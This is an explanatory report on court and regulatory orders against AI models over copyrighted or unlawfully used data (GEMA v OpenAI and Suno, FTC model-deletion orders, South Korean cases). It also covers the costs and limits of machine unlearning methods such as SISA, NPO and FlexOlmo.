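The court still issued the order against OpenAI. German courts presume that someone who has infringed a right will do so again. According to LG München I, only a serious and unconditional promise to stop, backed by a penalty, removes the presumption, and OpenAI had not given one. This rule is sensible for AI models, since a provider that has kept the old weights can easily bring a retired model back.

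The order also limits rollback. If a new model were faulty, OpenAI could not lawfully return German users to GPT-4 unless GEMA agreed or the weights no longer contained the lyrics. An engineer choosing a fallback version would need to know which snapshots a court has ruled on, and in which countries.

How the order applies to later models is less clear. It prohibits copies of the lyrics in language models generally, but it mentions GPT-4 and GPT-4o as the versions in which the infringement happened. German courts usually apply an injunction to acts that are essentially the same as the prohibited one, so the order probably covers GPT-5 if that model has memorised "Männer". But the court did not examine GPT-5, so GEMA would have to test it and then ask for a fine.

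In practice, the order constrains how OpenAI trains future models. The company can leave the lyrics out, license them or try to prevent the model from memorising them. The court noted that researchers suspect repetition in the training data is the main cause of memorisation, and GEMA had suggested that OpenAI remove duplicates more effectively. That would take less work than finding every protected text, but it would not guarantee that a given song is gone.

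OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court (case no. 6 U 3662/25 e). *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, still described the case as under appeal on 19 August 2026.

### Four orders against Suno

Suno's software generates complete songs from a text description. GEMA sued over the music of six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". According to LG München I (2026), Suno had taken the recordings from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier to downloads.

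GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They ran the same prompt between 4 and 176 times for each song and submitted the output closest to the original. Suno counted 338 attempts and argued that GEMA had forced the resemblance. The court disagreed because the prompts did not describe the music. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* predicts that this finding will be a focus of any appeal. The repeated prompting is the weakest part of the evidence, because the closest match from up to 176 attempts shows that the model can reproduce a tune, but not that ordinary users often get one. The court addressed this point when it rejected Suno's fair use defence, reasoning that with 2.2 million visitors in one month, even one success in 176 would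 affect the market.

The court split its prohibition into four orders:

- Training: Suno may not copy the songs in the United States in order to train a music model.
- Storage: Suno may not store the songs in Germany as parameters or other data structures in such a model.
- Offer: Suno may not make the songs accessible to the public in Germany by offering such a model or an application that uses it.
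- Output: Suno may not reproduce or publicly communicate adaptations of the songs like the ones in GEMA's evidence.

The orders on training and storage name versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's generator, and the order on the offer refers back to the model described in those orders. GEMA had produced its recordings with the same two versions. As in the OpenAI case, the version numbers identify where the infringement happened, but the prohibition is not limited to those versions.

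The division into four prevents some obvious ways of avoiding the ruling. Suno had copies of its model on servers in Germany to shorten response times. It could satisfy the storage order by moving them abroad, but it would still be offering the model to people in Germany. Morrison Foerster calls the court's finding that the mere offer infringes copyright particularly far-reaching. Training in the United States did not protect Suno either, because the court applied US copyright law and decided that the training was not fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without consent. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* describes this as the first European ruling in which training done entirely outside the EU led to liability under German jurisdiction. The court based its power to judge the American training on a German statute for collecting societies, so publishers and record labels could not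 rely on it.

Suno also argued that an order about training was pointless because it had finished training both versions. For this part of the case, the Munich court applied a US rule that when a defendant stops voluntarily after being sued, the case continues unless the defendant clearly shows that the conduct can't reasonably be expected to recur. Suno had not shown this. The result was the same as under German law in the OpenAI case, where a company also could not make an order unnecessary just by saying that a version was no longer current. In any case, Suno's models were still running.

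By then Suno had introduced filters against copyrighted lyrics, limits on uploads and the use of artists' names, and a procedure for reporting infringing songs. GEMA replied that none of these measures had existed when it sued, and that they only affect outputs while the memorised songs stay in the model. As of August 2026, the judgment was not final.

### Cases that left the models alone

The English High Court ruled on Getty Images v Stability AI a week before the OpenAI judgment. Getty, a picture agency, argued that Stability's image generator was an "infringing copy" and therefore unlawful to bring into the United Kingdom. According to Simmons & Simmons, the court found no memorisation in that model and held that it was not an infringing copy. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. The Court of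 Appeal scheduled a hearing for 10 November 2026.

Bartz v Anthropic, a case brought by American authors, ended in a settlement in 2025. The judge had decided that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. It kept the models it had trained. Destroying the files takes nothing out of the weights, so the settlement did not affect anyone who was using Claude. (Some American regulators have gone further and ordered companies to destroy the models as well.)

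The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024. OpenAI told ANI that it had put the agency's website on a block list for future training. The court's July 2026 decision was also more favourable to the developer than the Munich judgments.

The English and American results conflict with Munich's less than they seem to, because the facts differed. The Munich court had before it lyrics and melodies that the models had produced from simple prompts, while the English court found that the model had memorised nothing. The Munich court distinguished Bartz because the American court had seen no outputs that closely resembled the books, and added that not all models memorise their training data. An English court might well decide differently about a model that outputs the lyrics of "Männer" on request, but this is untested.

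The Court of Justice could settle the matter for EU countries in Like Company v Google, a Hungarian publisher's case over the Gemini chatbot's use of press articles. It had not ruled by early November 2026. On 3 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, the court's Advocate General gave a non-binding opinion that chatbots may infringe publishers' rights when they reuse press articles in real time.

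The ruling may have little bearing on songs inside a model, because real-time reuse is mostly a matter of search. But the Hungarian court also asked about the right of reproduction and the exception for text and data mining, according to Google's lawyers at Hengeler Mueller. The Munich cases depend on both. GEMA asked the Munich court to refer questions to the Court of Justice in the OpenAI case, and Suno asked for the same in its own. The court refused both because it considered the law clear enough.

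### How a defendant could comply

Neither Munich judgment prescribes a method. The table shows whether each of five possible measures would satisfy each of the four orders against Suno. These answers are an interpretation, and a court deciding on a fine could disagree with some of them.

| Measure | Training | Storage | Offer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | No | No | Doubtful | Yes, if it works |
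| Blocking users in Germany | No | Only if the model also leaves German servers | Yes | Probably |
| Licence from GEMA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining without the songs | Yes | Yes, once the old version is gone | Yes, once the old version is gone | Yes, once the old version is gone |
| Withdrawing the old version | No | Only if the model also leaves German servers | Yes | Yes |

A filter is the cheapest measure and the most likely to cause disputes. GEMA proved that the models contained the songs by extracting them. A good filter would prevent this, so GEMA would struggle to show that a new model infringes, even though the copy in the weights would still be unlawful. LG München I held that a copy can exist even if finding it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. It also mentioned that memorised passages can be detected without comparing texts, by measuring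 the probability a model assigns to each next word, which is high for such passages. However, a provider can withhold the data this requires. A filter could therefore make the storage order very hard to enforce, though it would not satisfy the order.

A geographic block would protect the songs in Germany without changing the weights used elsewhere. OpenAI said it might leave Germany and gave this as a reason for the court to refuse the injunction. There is no sign that it has left.

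The court recommended a licence to both companies. A licence makes the existing copies lawful without changing the model. Licensing may be GEMA's main goal. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that GEMA intends to charge fees for training as well as for outputs. According to Bristows, GEMA also launched a licensed dataset of around 178,000 sound files for companies that train music models, just over a week before the Suno judgment.

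Suno has been taking licences from rights holders other than GEMA. It settled with Warner Music in November 2025, and about two weeks after the Munich judgment it announced a deal with the German music company BMG. Neither deal lifts the orders by itself, because the orders require GEMA's consent. The Warner deal may still change Suno's models more than the judgment does. The two companies said when announcing it that Suno would introduce new, licensed models in 2026 and then retire the existing ones.

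The court had retraining in mind when it refused OpenAI a grace period. There is no public sign that OpenAI or Suno has retrained a model to remove GEMA's songs.

OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4 and GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but the court's judgment does not explain these retirements. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from the German chatbot before the court held a hearing. It removed GPT-4o in February 2026, three months after the judgment, but that model already had a successor. Software companies could still use GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI replaces its models every few months anyway, and the order mainly affects what it may put into the next one.

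## When have regulators ordered whole models destroyed?

The Munich court told OpenAI to stop reproducing nine songs but did not order it to destroy the models that contained them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has imposed this harsher remedy on at least ten companies. Its orders, made between 2019 and January 2025, required them to delete data they had wrongly collected or used, along with any models or algorithms built from it. South Korea's privacy regulator issued a similar order in 2025. All the models were specialised tools, such as face recognition systems, rather than large general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT.

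### Why the FTC deletes models

No American statute mentions model deletion. The FTC relies on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which covers companies that break their own privacy promises. It can agree on an order with a company in a settlement, or ask a court for a permanent injunction, in which case the judge weighs the interests of both sides and of the public. In a law review article, *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) found no court ruling on the remedy and no company that had challenged the FTC's authority to use it. The FTC settles nearly all its privacy cases, and a company that settles usually gives up its right to contest the order.

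Regulators order models destroyed to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had. If a company deletes only the data, it keeps a model trained on it. When the FTC fined Google in 2019 for collecting children's data on YouTube, Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the fine did not address the value the data had added to YouTube's algorithm. Two years later, the FTC proposed that the photo company Everalbum delete its face recognition technology. Chopra wrote that the company would have to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and called this "an important course correction".

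The FTC also had few ways to make such a company pay. The law firm Perkins Coie pointed out that the agency cannot obtain civil penalties for this kind of deception, and the Everalbum settlement included no money. In 2021 the Supreme Court also decided that the FTC could not use its injunction power to recover a company's gains. Wilf-Townsend thinks model deletion survives that decision, because it involves no payment and prevents future use of the model. This is probably right, but it makes the remedy's other name, algorithmic disgorgement, rather misleading, because ordinary disgorgement requires a wrongdoer to hand over a profit and deletion transfers nothing to anyone.

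### What companies had to destroy

The wording has stayed much the same since the first order. The table shows five of the cases, as Wilf-Townsend describes them.

| Company and year of order | Data | What had to go besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Personal information from tens of millions of Facebook users | Any algorithms or equations that originated even partly from the data, which the company had used to target advertisements |
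| Everalbum, 2021 | Face data from users of a photo app | Any models or algorithms developed even partly with the data |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its app Kurbo, 2022 | Information about children, collected through a weight-loss app | The same, in nearly identical words |
| Ring, 2023 | Customers' home video recordings | Models developed from reviewing and labelling the recordings, unless deletion was technically infeasible |
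| Rite Aid, 2024 | Customers' photos and videos used in a face recognition system | Any data, models or algorithms derived even partly from them |

Of these orders, the one against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, most resembles a safety measure. The FTC charged that the company's system was biased and had misidentified customers as criminals, so its complaint concerned the system's effects on people in the shops as well as the data.

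The Everalbum case shows what such an order involves in practice. The company's app, Ever, stored photos and used face recognition to group them by the people in them. According to the FTC, Everalbum misled users about their control over face recognition and let people believe that it deleted their photos when they deactivated their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set these deadlines, counted from the day the order was issued:

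- 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
- 90 days to delete face embeddings, which are numerical descriptions of a face, unless the user had expressly consented to them.
- 90 days to delete every model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with face or other biometric data from Ever's users.

The last item extended beyond the deactivated accounts to models trained on the faces of people who were still using the app, and it had no exception for users who consented later. Perkins Coie found this unusual because the FTC had described the training in its complaint without charging it as a violation.

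Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement for each deletion, sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that another law required it to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit, but it had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. It also had to file a compliance report after a year. FTC staff could demand records, interview employees and pose as customers, but the order did not require an outside expert to search the company's storage for leftover copies. An engineer may have copied a model's weight files to several places, so a company could swear in good faith that it had deleted a model and still have missed a copy.

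The words "in whole or in part" also limit what a company can do with its other versions. If it retrains its current model on clean data but keeps an old snapshot, the snapshot still falls under the order, and a newer model that started from the old weights probably does too. Machine unlearning would be of little use, because even if it removed every trace of the data, the company would still have developed the model with that data. The only safe fallback is a version that never used the data, and to find one the company needs records of which data went into which version, known as data lineage.

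### The models that Amazon kept

The FTC has not used the remedy every time it could have. In 2023, for example, it charged Amazon with keeping recordings of children's voices unlawfully and using them to train Alexa's voice recognition. It also alleged that Amazon had repeatedly discovered that it was failing to delete location data at customers' request, and had not fixed the problem.

Amazon nevertheless kept its existing models, and Alexa users could carry on with the same one. The order only prevented Amazon from later creating or improving models with the recordings it had to delete. Wilf-Townsend is right to treat this prospective exclusion separately from model deletion, although some commentators have counted it as a deletion case. Alexa was much more widely used than Ever, so an order to delete its model would have better tested whether the FTC was willing to take a popular model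 away from its users.

### Did anyone order Clarifai to delete its models?

In April 2026 the AI company Clarifai said it had deleted about three million photos from the dating site OkCupid, along with the face recognition models it had trained on them. This came shortly after an FTC settlement, but the court papers show that the settlement did not order the deletion of any models.

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), Clarifai's chief executive emailed one of OkCupid's founders in September 2014 to ask for large sets of user photos. OkCupid, whose founders had invested in Clarifai, handed over nearly three million photos with demographic and location data. Clarifai paid nothing, and there was no formal agreement or limit on how it could use them. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow the transfer, and the FTC alleged that OkCupid and its owner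 spent years denying it.

The FTC opened its investigation after a newspaper article in 2019 and had to go to court to make OkCupid supply information, according to the FTC. On 30 March 2026 it filed the complaint together with a settlement. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids OkCupid's operating company and an affiliate, Match Group Americas, to misrepresent how they handle personal data. Clarifai is not a party to the order. The order does not require anyone to delete a photo or a model, and the complaint did not specifically ask for deletion.

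Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. On 16 April, Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. The claim about the models therefore comes from Clarifai's statement to Trahan's office, not from its known certification to the FTC.

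The FTC therefore did not order the deletion. It is less clear whether Clarifai volunteered it or agreed to it privately. Companies don't normally send certificates to a regulator unprompted, so the FTC may well have asked for one, but neither the court papers nor Reuters' report mentions a request. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, so it would have had difficulty imposing anything on the company.

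Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. It said it had not shared the photos with third parties, but that does not show whether it had licensed the models. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that models derived from the photos could still exist elsewhere. If Clarifai trained on the photos soon after receiving them, it may have benefited from the resulting models for a decade, and deleting them in 2026 would have removed very little of that benefit.

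Trahan said the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place". An FTC spokesperson called the issue baseless and accused Democrats of inventing it. One settlement is weak evidence that the agency has lost interest in model deletion, especially since the defendant was not the company that trained the models, but it differs sharply from the settlement with Everalbum.

### Two cases in South Korea

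In South Korea, one company announced a deletion itself, and the regulator ordered another. Scatter Lab, a start-up, trained its chatbot Lee Luda on private messages that people had submitted to the company's other apps, including one that analysed their relationships. After a public outcry in January 2021, Scatter Lab took the chatbot offline and said it would destroy the underlying dialogue model. The Personal Information Protection Commission did not fine the company until that April.

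The order came in January 2025. Kakao Pay, a payment service, had passed its users' data to the Chinese-owned payment company Alipay without proper consent. Alipay used the data to build a model that scored how likely a user was to have too little money for a payment, and Apple used the scores. The commission fined Kakao Pay and Apple and ordered Alipay to destroy the model.

Of the models in these cases, Lee Luda was the most like a modern chatbot, though it was a companion with one fixed character and far smaller than today's general-purpose models. Alipay's model was as specialised as Everalbum's. It produced a score for one purpose, and the data from Kakao Pay was central to it.

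### Is destruction out of proportion?

Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion was plausibly reasonable in the FTC's cases up to 2025, but he would object if a regulator or court applied the same wording to a large language model. He calls the wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because one unlawful item in the training data would be enough to require deleting the whole model.

He illustrates this with Shakespeare. The complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, and OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion, so they would make up about 0.000009% of the training data. GPT-4 would be nearly as good at writing software or translating documents without them. But if OpenAI had used them unlawfully, the standard FTC wording would require it to destroy the model, as it would if the company had unlawfully used a single 500-word blog post.

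This is hard to reconcile with disgorgement, which normally takes only the profit that comes from the wrong. Wilf-Townsend also worries about private lawsuits. A regulator can decide not to ask for deletion when it would be excessive, but a private claimant has every reason to threaten a company's main product and demand a settlement far larger than the harm. The New York Times has already asked a court to destroy OpenAI's models that incorporate its articles. The US Copyright Act allows a court to order the destruction of items that people can use to make unlawful copies, but does not require it to.

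Supporters of the remedy reply that it is meant to be severe. Large technology companies can treat a fine as a business expense, and regulators find it difficult to put a price on a loss of privacy, which deletion does not require them to do. Unlike a single payment, deletion also ends any harm from continued use of the model, such as the disclosure of private information it has memorised. Wilf-Townsend agrees with much of this, and adds that courts may sometimes prefer deletion because it is simpler than supervising a company's filters for years.

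He proposes that courts first estimate roughly how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, as was probably true of Cambridge Analytica, deletion is appropriate. If only a little does, the court should consider whether the company knowingly broke the law, how much harm the model would go on causing, who else depends on it, and whether a filter, further training or a compulsory licence would be enough. He compares an honest developer to someone who accidentally builds a few inches over a neighbour's boundary, in which case courts often let the building stand and make the builder pay for the land.

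The objection is convincing for a single blog post. But the proposed test has a weakness, because the more data a company takes, the smaller each person's share of the model becomes. A developer that copied from a million people could show that none of them contributed much. Wilf-Townsend proposes letting such people sue together, so that the court considers their combined interests. That might work for authors whose books appear on a list. It would be much harder for people who don't know that their data is in the model.

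### What the orders give companies a reason to build

Deleting a model takes no special technical ability. A company has to find every copy, remove the model from its products and swear that it has done so. Good records make this easier. Eran Kahana, a lawyer quoted in Andrews's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, advises companies to make their data traceable while they are building a model, because a company that cannot separate out the disputed material may have to destroy everything.

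A company that is allowed to retrain a small, specialised model loses the product only until it builds a replacement. Everalbum, for example, could lawfully build a new face recognition model if it first told users what it would do with their biometric data and obtained their express consent.

Retraining would cost the developer of a large general-purpose model far more, and no regulator has yet forced such a developer to do it. Anthropic's settlement with American authors required it to destroy pirated books but not its models. Because the threat is large but has so far been remote, the cheaper precautions are to check the origin of data before training and to settle disputes before anyone asks a judge for deletion. Even good records carry a risk for such a company, because a regulator could use them to identify exactly which models to order destroyed.

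## How can data be removed from trained weights, and at what cost?

The surest way to remove data from a model is to retrain it without that data. Retraining a leading model probably costs several hundred million dollars, so researchers have developed cheaper methods of machine unlearning. Some of these methods guarantee that the data's influence is gone, but developers can rarely apply them to large language models. Developers can use the others on almost any model, but in tests from 2025 and 2026 the supposedly removed material often came back.

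### What it costs to retrain a leading model

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-4 cost $40 million in energy and hardware, counting only the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart of estimates from the research group Epoch AI that runs to July 2026, shows the most expensive training run costing roughly ten times as much, or about $400 million in 2023 dollars, though the estimates are very uncertain.

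Retraining a model should be much cheaper than developing it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments, which a company would not need to repeat after removing some documents. It would still have to repeat the later rounds of training that turn the model into an assistant, and test the result before release.

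A large developer could occasionally afford a new training run. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a $400 million run would be about 4% of one quarter's spending. But no developer could pay for a new run after every complaint. Even if one run covered 10,000 requests, it would cost $40,000 per request, and the company could not use those chips to train its next model during the run. Training also produces greenhouse gas emissions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the emissions from training xAI's Grok 4 at 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent.

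### What exact unlearning guarantees

If a company trains a model twice on the same data, it gets different weights each time, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. So nobody can expect an unlearned model to have exactly the same weights as a retrained one. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) instead defines unlearning as exact if training on all the data and then unlearning one person's data is as likely to produce any given model as training without that person's data from the start.

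Let D be the full training data, F the part to forget, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if U(A(D), F) has the same probability distribution as A(D without F). Retraining from scratch without F meets this definition.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights until the model behaves roughly like one that was never trained on the data. This takes far less computing than retraining, but it does not guarantee that the data's influence has been removed.

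Differential privacy is a training technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. Erasure requires that the data have no effect, but Bourtoule and colleagues point out that the limit can't be zero, since a model could not learn anything if no example affected it. Shrishak, in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, a report commissioned by the European Data Protection Board, suggests combining differential privacy with a policy of retiring models. A company would delete the person's data from its files straight away but replace the model only after enough requests had accumulated.

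### Retraining only the affected part

Bourtoule and colleagues' own method, SISA, is the best-known form of exact unlearning short of full retraining. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It works as follows:

1. The developer divides the training data at random into shards, with each item in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. These models exchange no information, so an item can only affect the model for its own shard.
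3. Within a shard, it adds the data in slices, and saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, before adding each slice.
4. To answer a question, it runs all the models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.
5. To delete an item, it finds the item's shard and slice, goes back to the checkpoint from just before that slice, and retrains that one model from there without the item.

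The last step is a small-scale rollback. The checkpoint is safe to use because the developer saved it before training the model on the item. Most of the reduction in work comes from the shards. If the item is equally likely to be in any slice, even a very large number of slices reduces the average work for one request by only a third.

The amount of retraining that sharding avoids depends on how many deletion requests arrive together. Suppose there are S shards and k requests, each equally likely to fall in any shard. A given shard is unaffected by one request with probability 1 − 1/S, and by any of the k requests with probability (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^k). The table gives the results for 20 shards, ignoring slices.

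| Requests | Shards to retrain, on average | Cost as one batch, compared with full retraining | Cost one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 8 | 40% | 50% |
| 60 | 19 | 95% | 300% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% | 500% |

Batching saves work because several requests often fall in the same shard, which then needs only one retraining. The saving is small for ten requests, but a company that handled a hundred one at a time would do the work of five full retrainings. This saving also supports CNIL's preference for periodic retraining. With a batch of a hundred, however, SISA has little advantage over an ordinary model because the company must retrain nearly everything. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit of SISA's usefulness at about three requests per shard, or 60 in this example.

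In experiments on simple tasks, SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. By the formula, 39 deletions affect about 17 of 20 shards, which explains most of the poor speed. Accuracy fell because each of the 20 models had only about 64 pictures per category to learn from.

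Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion, but *SoK* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that it also leaves the developer with more models to train and maintain. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), going from five shards to 200 cut the time to retrain one shard from about 0.2 seconds to 0.0035, while accuracy on a standard test of whether a text is positive or negative fell from 80.7% to 78.6%. That is a good trade-off, but the models tested take only a fraction of a second to train.

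### Why SISA doesn't suit chatbots

To build a chatbot with 20 shards, a developer would have to train 20 language models, each on a twentieth of the text, and run all of them to produce every word of an answer. Each would be weaker than a model trained on everything, and combining them would recover only part of the loss. According to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), methods like SISA are rarely practical for modern language models because they need specialised training pipelines and far more storage. *To forget is to preserve* (2026) states that a developer has to set up the shards from the beginning, so it can't add them to a model it has already trained.

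The arithmetic above assumes that each request concerns one item in one shard, but a news story about a politician or the lyric of a popular song appears on many websites. If 50 copies of a lyric are spread at random over 20 shards, removing them all means retraining about 18 shards. The developer could avoid this by putting all the copies in the same shard, but would have to find them before training.

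Bourtoule and colleagues limited the loss of accuracy by starting from a base model trained on public data and using shards only for the later training. With ten shards, this reduced the accuracy gap to about four percentage points on a task with 100 categories of pictures. This method might suit a hospital that adapts a language model to its patients' records. It would not help Arve Hjalmar Holmen or the songwriters that GEMA represents, because ChatGPT probably learned about them from the web text used to train the base model.

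### Pushing the text out of the weights

Most research on language models has therefore turned to approximate methods, many of which build on gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. For each word of the training text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. Gradient ascent instead adjusts the weights to increase the average loss on the text to be forgotten, known as the forget set, which makes the model less likely to produce that text.

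Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that it can keep pushing just as hard against text the model has already stopped producing. The weights move further from where they started, and the model soon produces gibberish, which the researchers call catastrophic collapse.

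Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is an alternative to gradient ascent that weakens as the unwanted text becomes less likely. Let r be the probability of the unwanted text under the altered model, divided by its probability under the original model. NPO minimises the average of (2/β) log(1 + r^β), which can't fall below zero. The engineer chooses β, a positive number. NPO pushes down the probability of each text with 2r^β / (1 + r^β) times the strength of gradient ascent. With β set to 1, the two methods push equally hard at the start, when r is 1. NPO's strength drops to 18% of gradient ascent's once the text is a tenth as likely as before, and to 2% once it is a hundredth as likely.

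Engineers usually combine either method with ordinary training on text that the model should keep, so that it does not lose unrelated abilities.

Model editing changes the weights more directly. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that uses task vectors. An engineer trains a copy of the model further on the unwanted material, then subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights. The differences, which make up the task vector, show roughly how that material changes the model. The engineer then subtracts them from the original weights to push the model in the opposite direction. Other editing methods alter a small group of weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. These methods seem well suited to correcting a false statement like the one about Holmen, but they do not trace or remove the influence of any document.

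### How much really goes away?

Early tests made these methods look promising. TOFU, a 2024 benchmark, consists of questions about 200 invented authors, so a model can know about them only from the benchmark's own training data. Zhang and colleagues reported that NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half or more of this material, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth. MUSE, also from 2024, used Harry Potter books and BBC news. Neither benchmark included attempts to recover what the model had supposedly forgotten.

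Qian and colleagues included such attempts in their tests. They applied six unlearning methods to three open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and measured how far each model's accuracy fell on questions about the facts to be forgotten. They then compressed the models to 4-bit precision and checked how many of the successfully forgotten answers returned. The table shows their results for direct questions.

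| Model | Gradient ascent: forgotten / returned | NPO: forgotten / returned | Task vector: forgotten / returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% / 86% | 72% / 82% | 59% / 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29% / 80% | 28% / 82% | 61% / 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% / 78% | 59% / 87% | 69% / 57% |

Compression, also called quantisation, is a routine way to make a model cheaper to run by rounding each weight to one of a few permitted values. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to the nearest tenth gives 0.5 in both cases, so the unlearning has no effect. Compression can easily erase the changes made by unlearning because engineers keep them small to protect the model's other abilities.

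Indirect questions also recovered some of the unlearned information. For example, a model that fails to give Tom Cruise's nationality may still correctly name his country's continent. On Llama, gradient ascent removed 72% of the answers to direct questions but only 33% when the model could reach the answer by ruling out alternatives.

The methods that removed facts more thoroughly also did more damage to the model's general ability. On one of the two datasets, a method called PALU made Llama forget 93% of the facts and kept most of them from returning, but the model's score on a test of general reasoning fell by half. Another method, RMU, preserved 99% of the reasoning score but removed little. None of the six methods did well at removing facts, preventing their recovery and preserving general ability all at once.

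Compressing a model doesn't always undo unlearning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) presents a method that still prevented nearly all word-for-word recitation of the MUSE books after 4-bit compression. It was less effective on the news articles, where the score for knowledge of the forgotten material rose by about nine points.

Further training can also bring material back, but the results are harder to interpret, because a model that learns a text quickly may never have lost it or may simply learn new texts quickly. The best comparison is with a model retrained without the text. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made that comparison on the TOFU benchmark. After gradient ascent or NPO, models rapidly recovered the forgotten answers when researchers trained them on the forget set again. The paper's own method slowed recovery but still fell short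 of retraining. *BLADE* (2026) compared eight methods on the same benchmark and reports that even the two strongest weakened after a single pass through the forgotten data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition that reduces recovery but does not prevent it.

Some unlearning that appears successful has actually broken the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), models treated with two variants of the unlearning method RMU regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the hazardous knowledge they were meant to forget after modest further training. Some models that regained little had changed so much that their general behaviour had collapsed.

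Almost all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, and Qian and colleagues tested factual knowledge, not memorised lyrics or private records. The percentages may not carry over. But the pattern is consistent enough that a company should treat approximate unlearning as a stronger filter, located in the weights, and not as deletion. Such a filter still has some value in a hosted model, because users can rephrase their questions but cannot compress or retrain the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do both.

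### Designing a model so that data can leave

Removal is easier if the developer plans for it. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, that lets data owners remove their data later. The model is a mixture of experts. It has parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router that selects which experts to use for each piece of text. Developers normally train all the experts together on all the data, but in FlexOlmo each expert belongs to one data owner.

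Ai2 trained a public model on a trillion tokens of web text. A data owner copies this model, adds a new expert, and trains only that expert and its router entry on the owner's data. Ai2 then combines the experts from different owners into one model. If an owner withdraws, Ai2 deletes that owner's expert and router entry, without further training. This removes everything the model learned from the owner's data, because that data never affected any other weights.

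Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven datasets that stood in for private collections, including news, Reddit posts and academic papers. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at most other things. They also tried to extract 10,000 mathematical documents by giving the model the opening of each one. They recovered 0.7% of the documents with the mathematics expert in place and 0.1% from the public model, which had not been trained on them, presumably because some of the texts were easy to guess.

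The loss in performance was modest. A version with four experts averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks. An ordinary mixture of experts scored 46.3 when Ai2 trained it with the same amount of computing, and 51.5 when Ai2 trained it on the same amount of data, which took about twice the computing.

FlexOlmo is the most convincing solution for a publisher that licenses its archive for three years and then wants it removed. It is much less useful for an individual, because it removes a whole collection at a time. One person's request would mean retraining the expert that learned from their data. That is affordable, since each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the amount used for the public model. But if the person appears in the public web text, the developer has to retrain the public model and then the experts that data owners built on it. Removing a publisher's expert would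 also leave copies of its articles from other people's websites in the public model.

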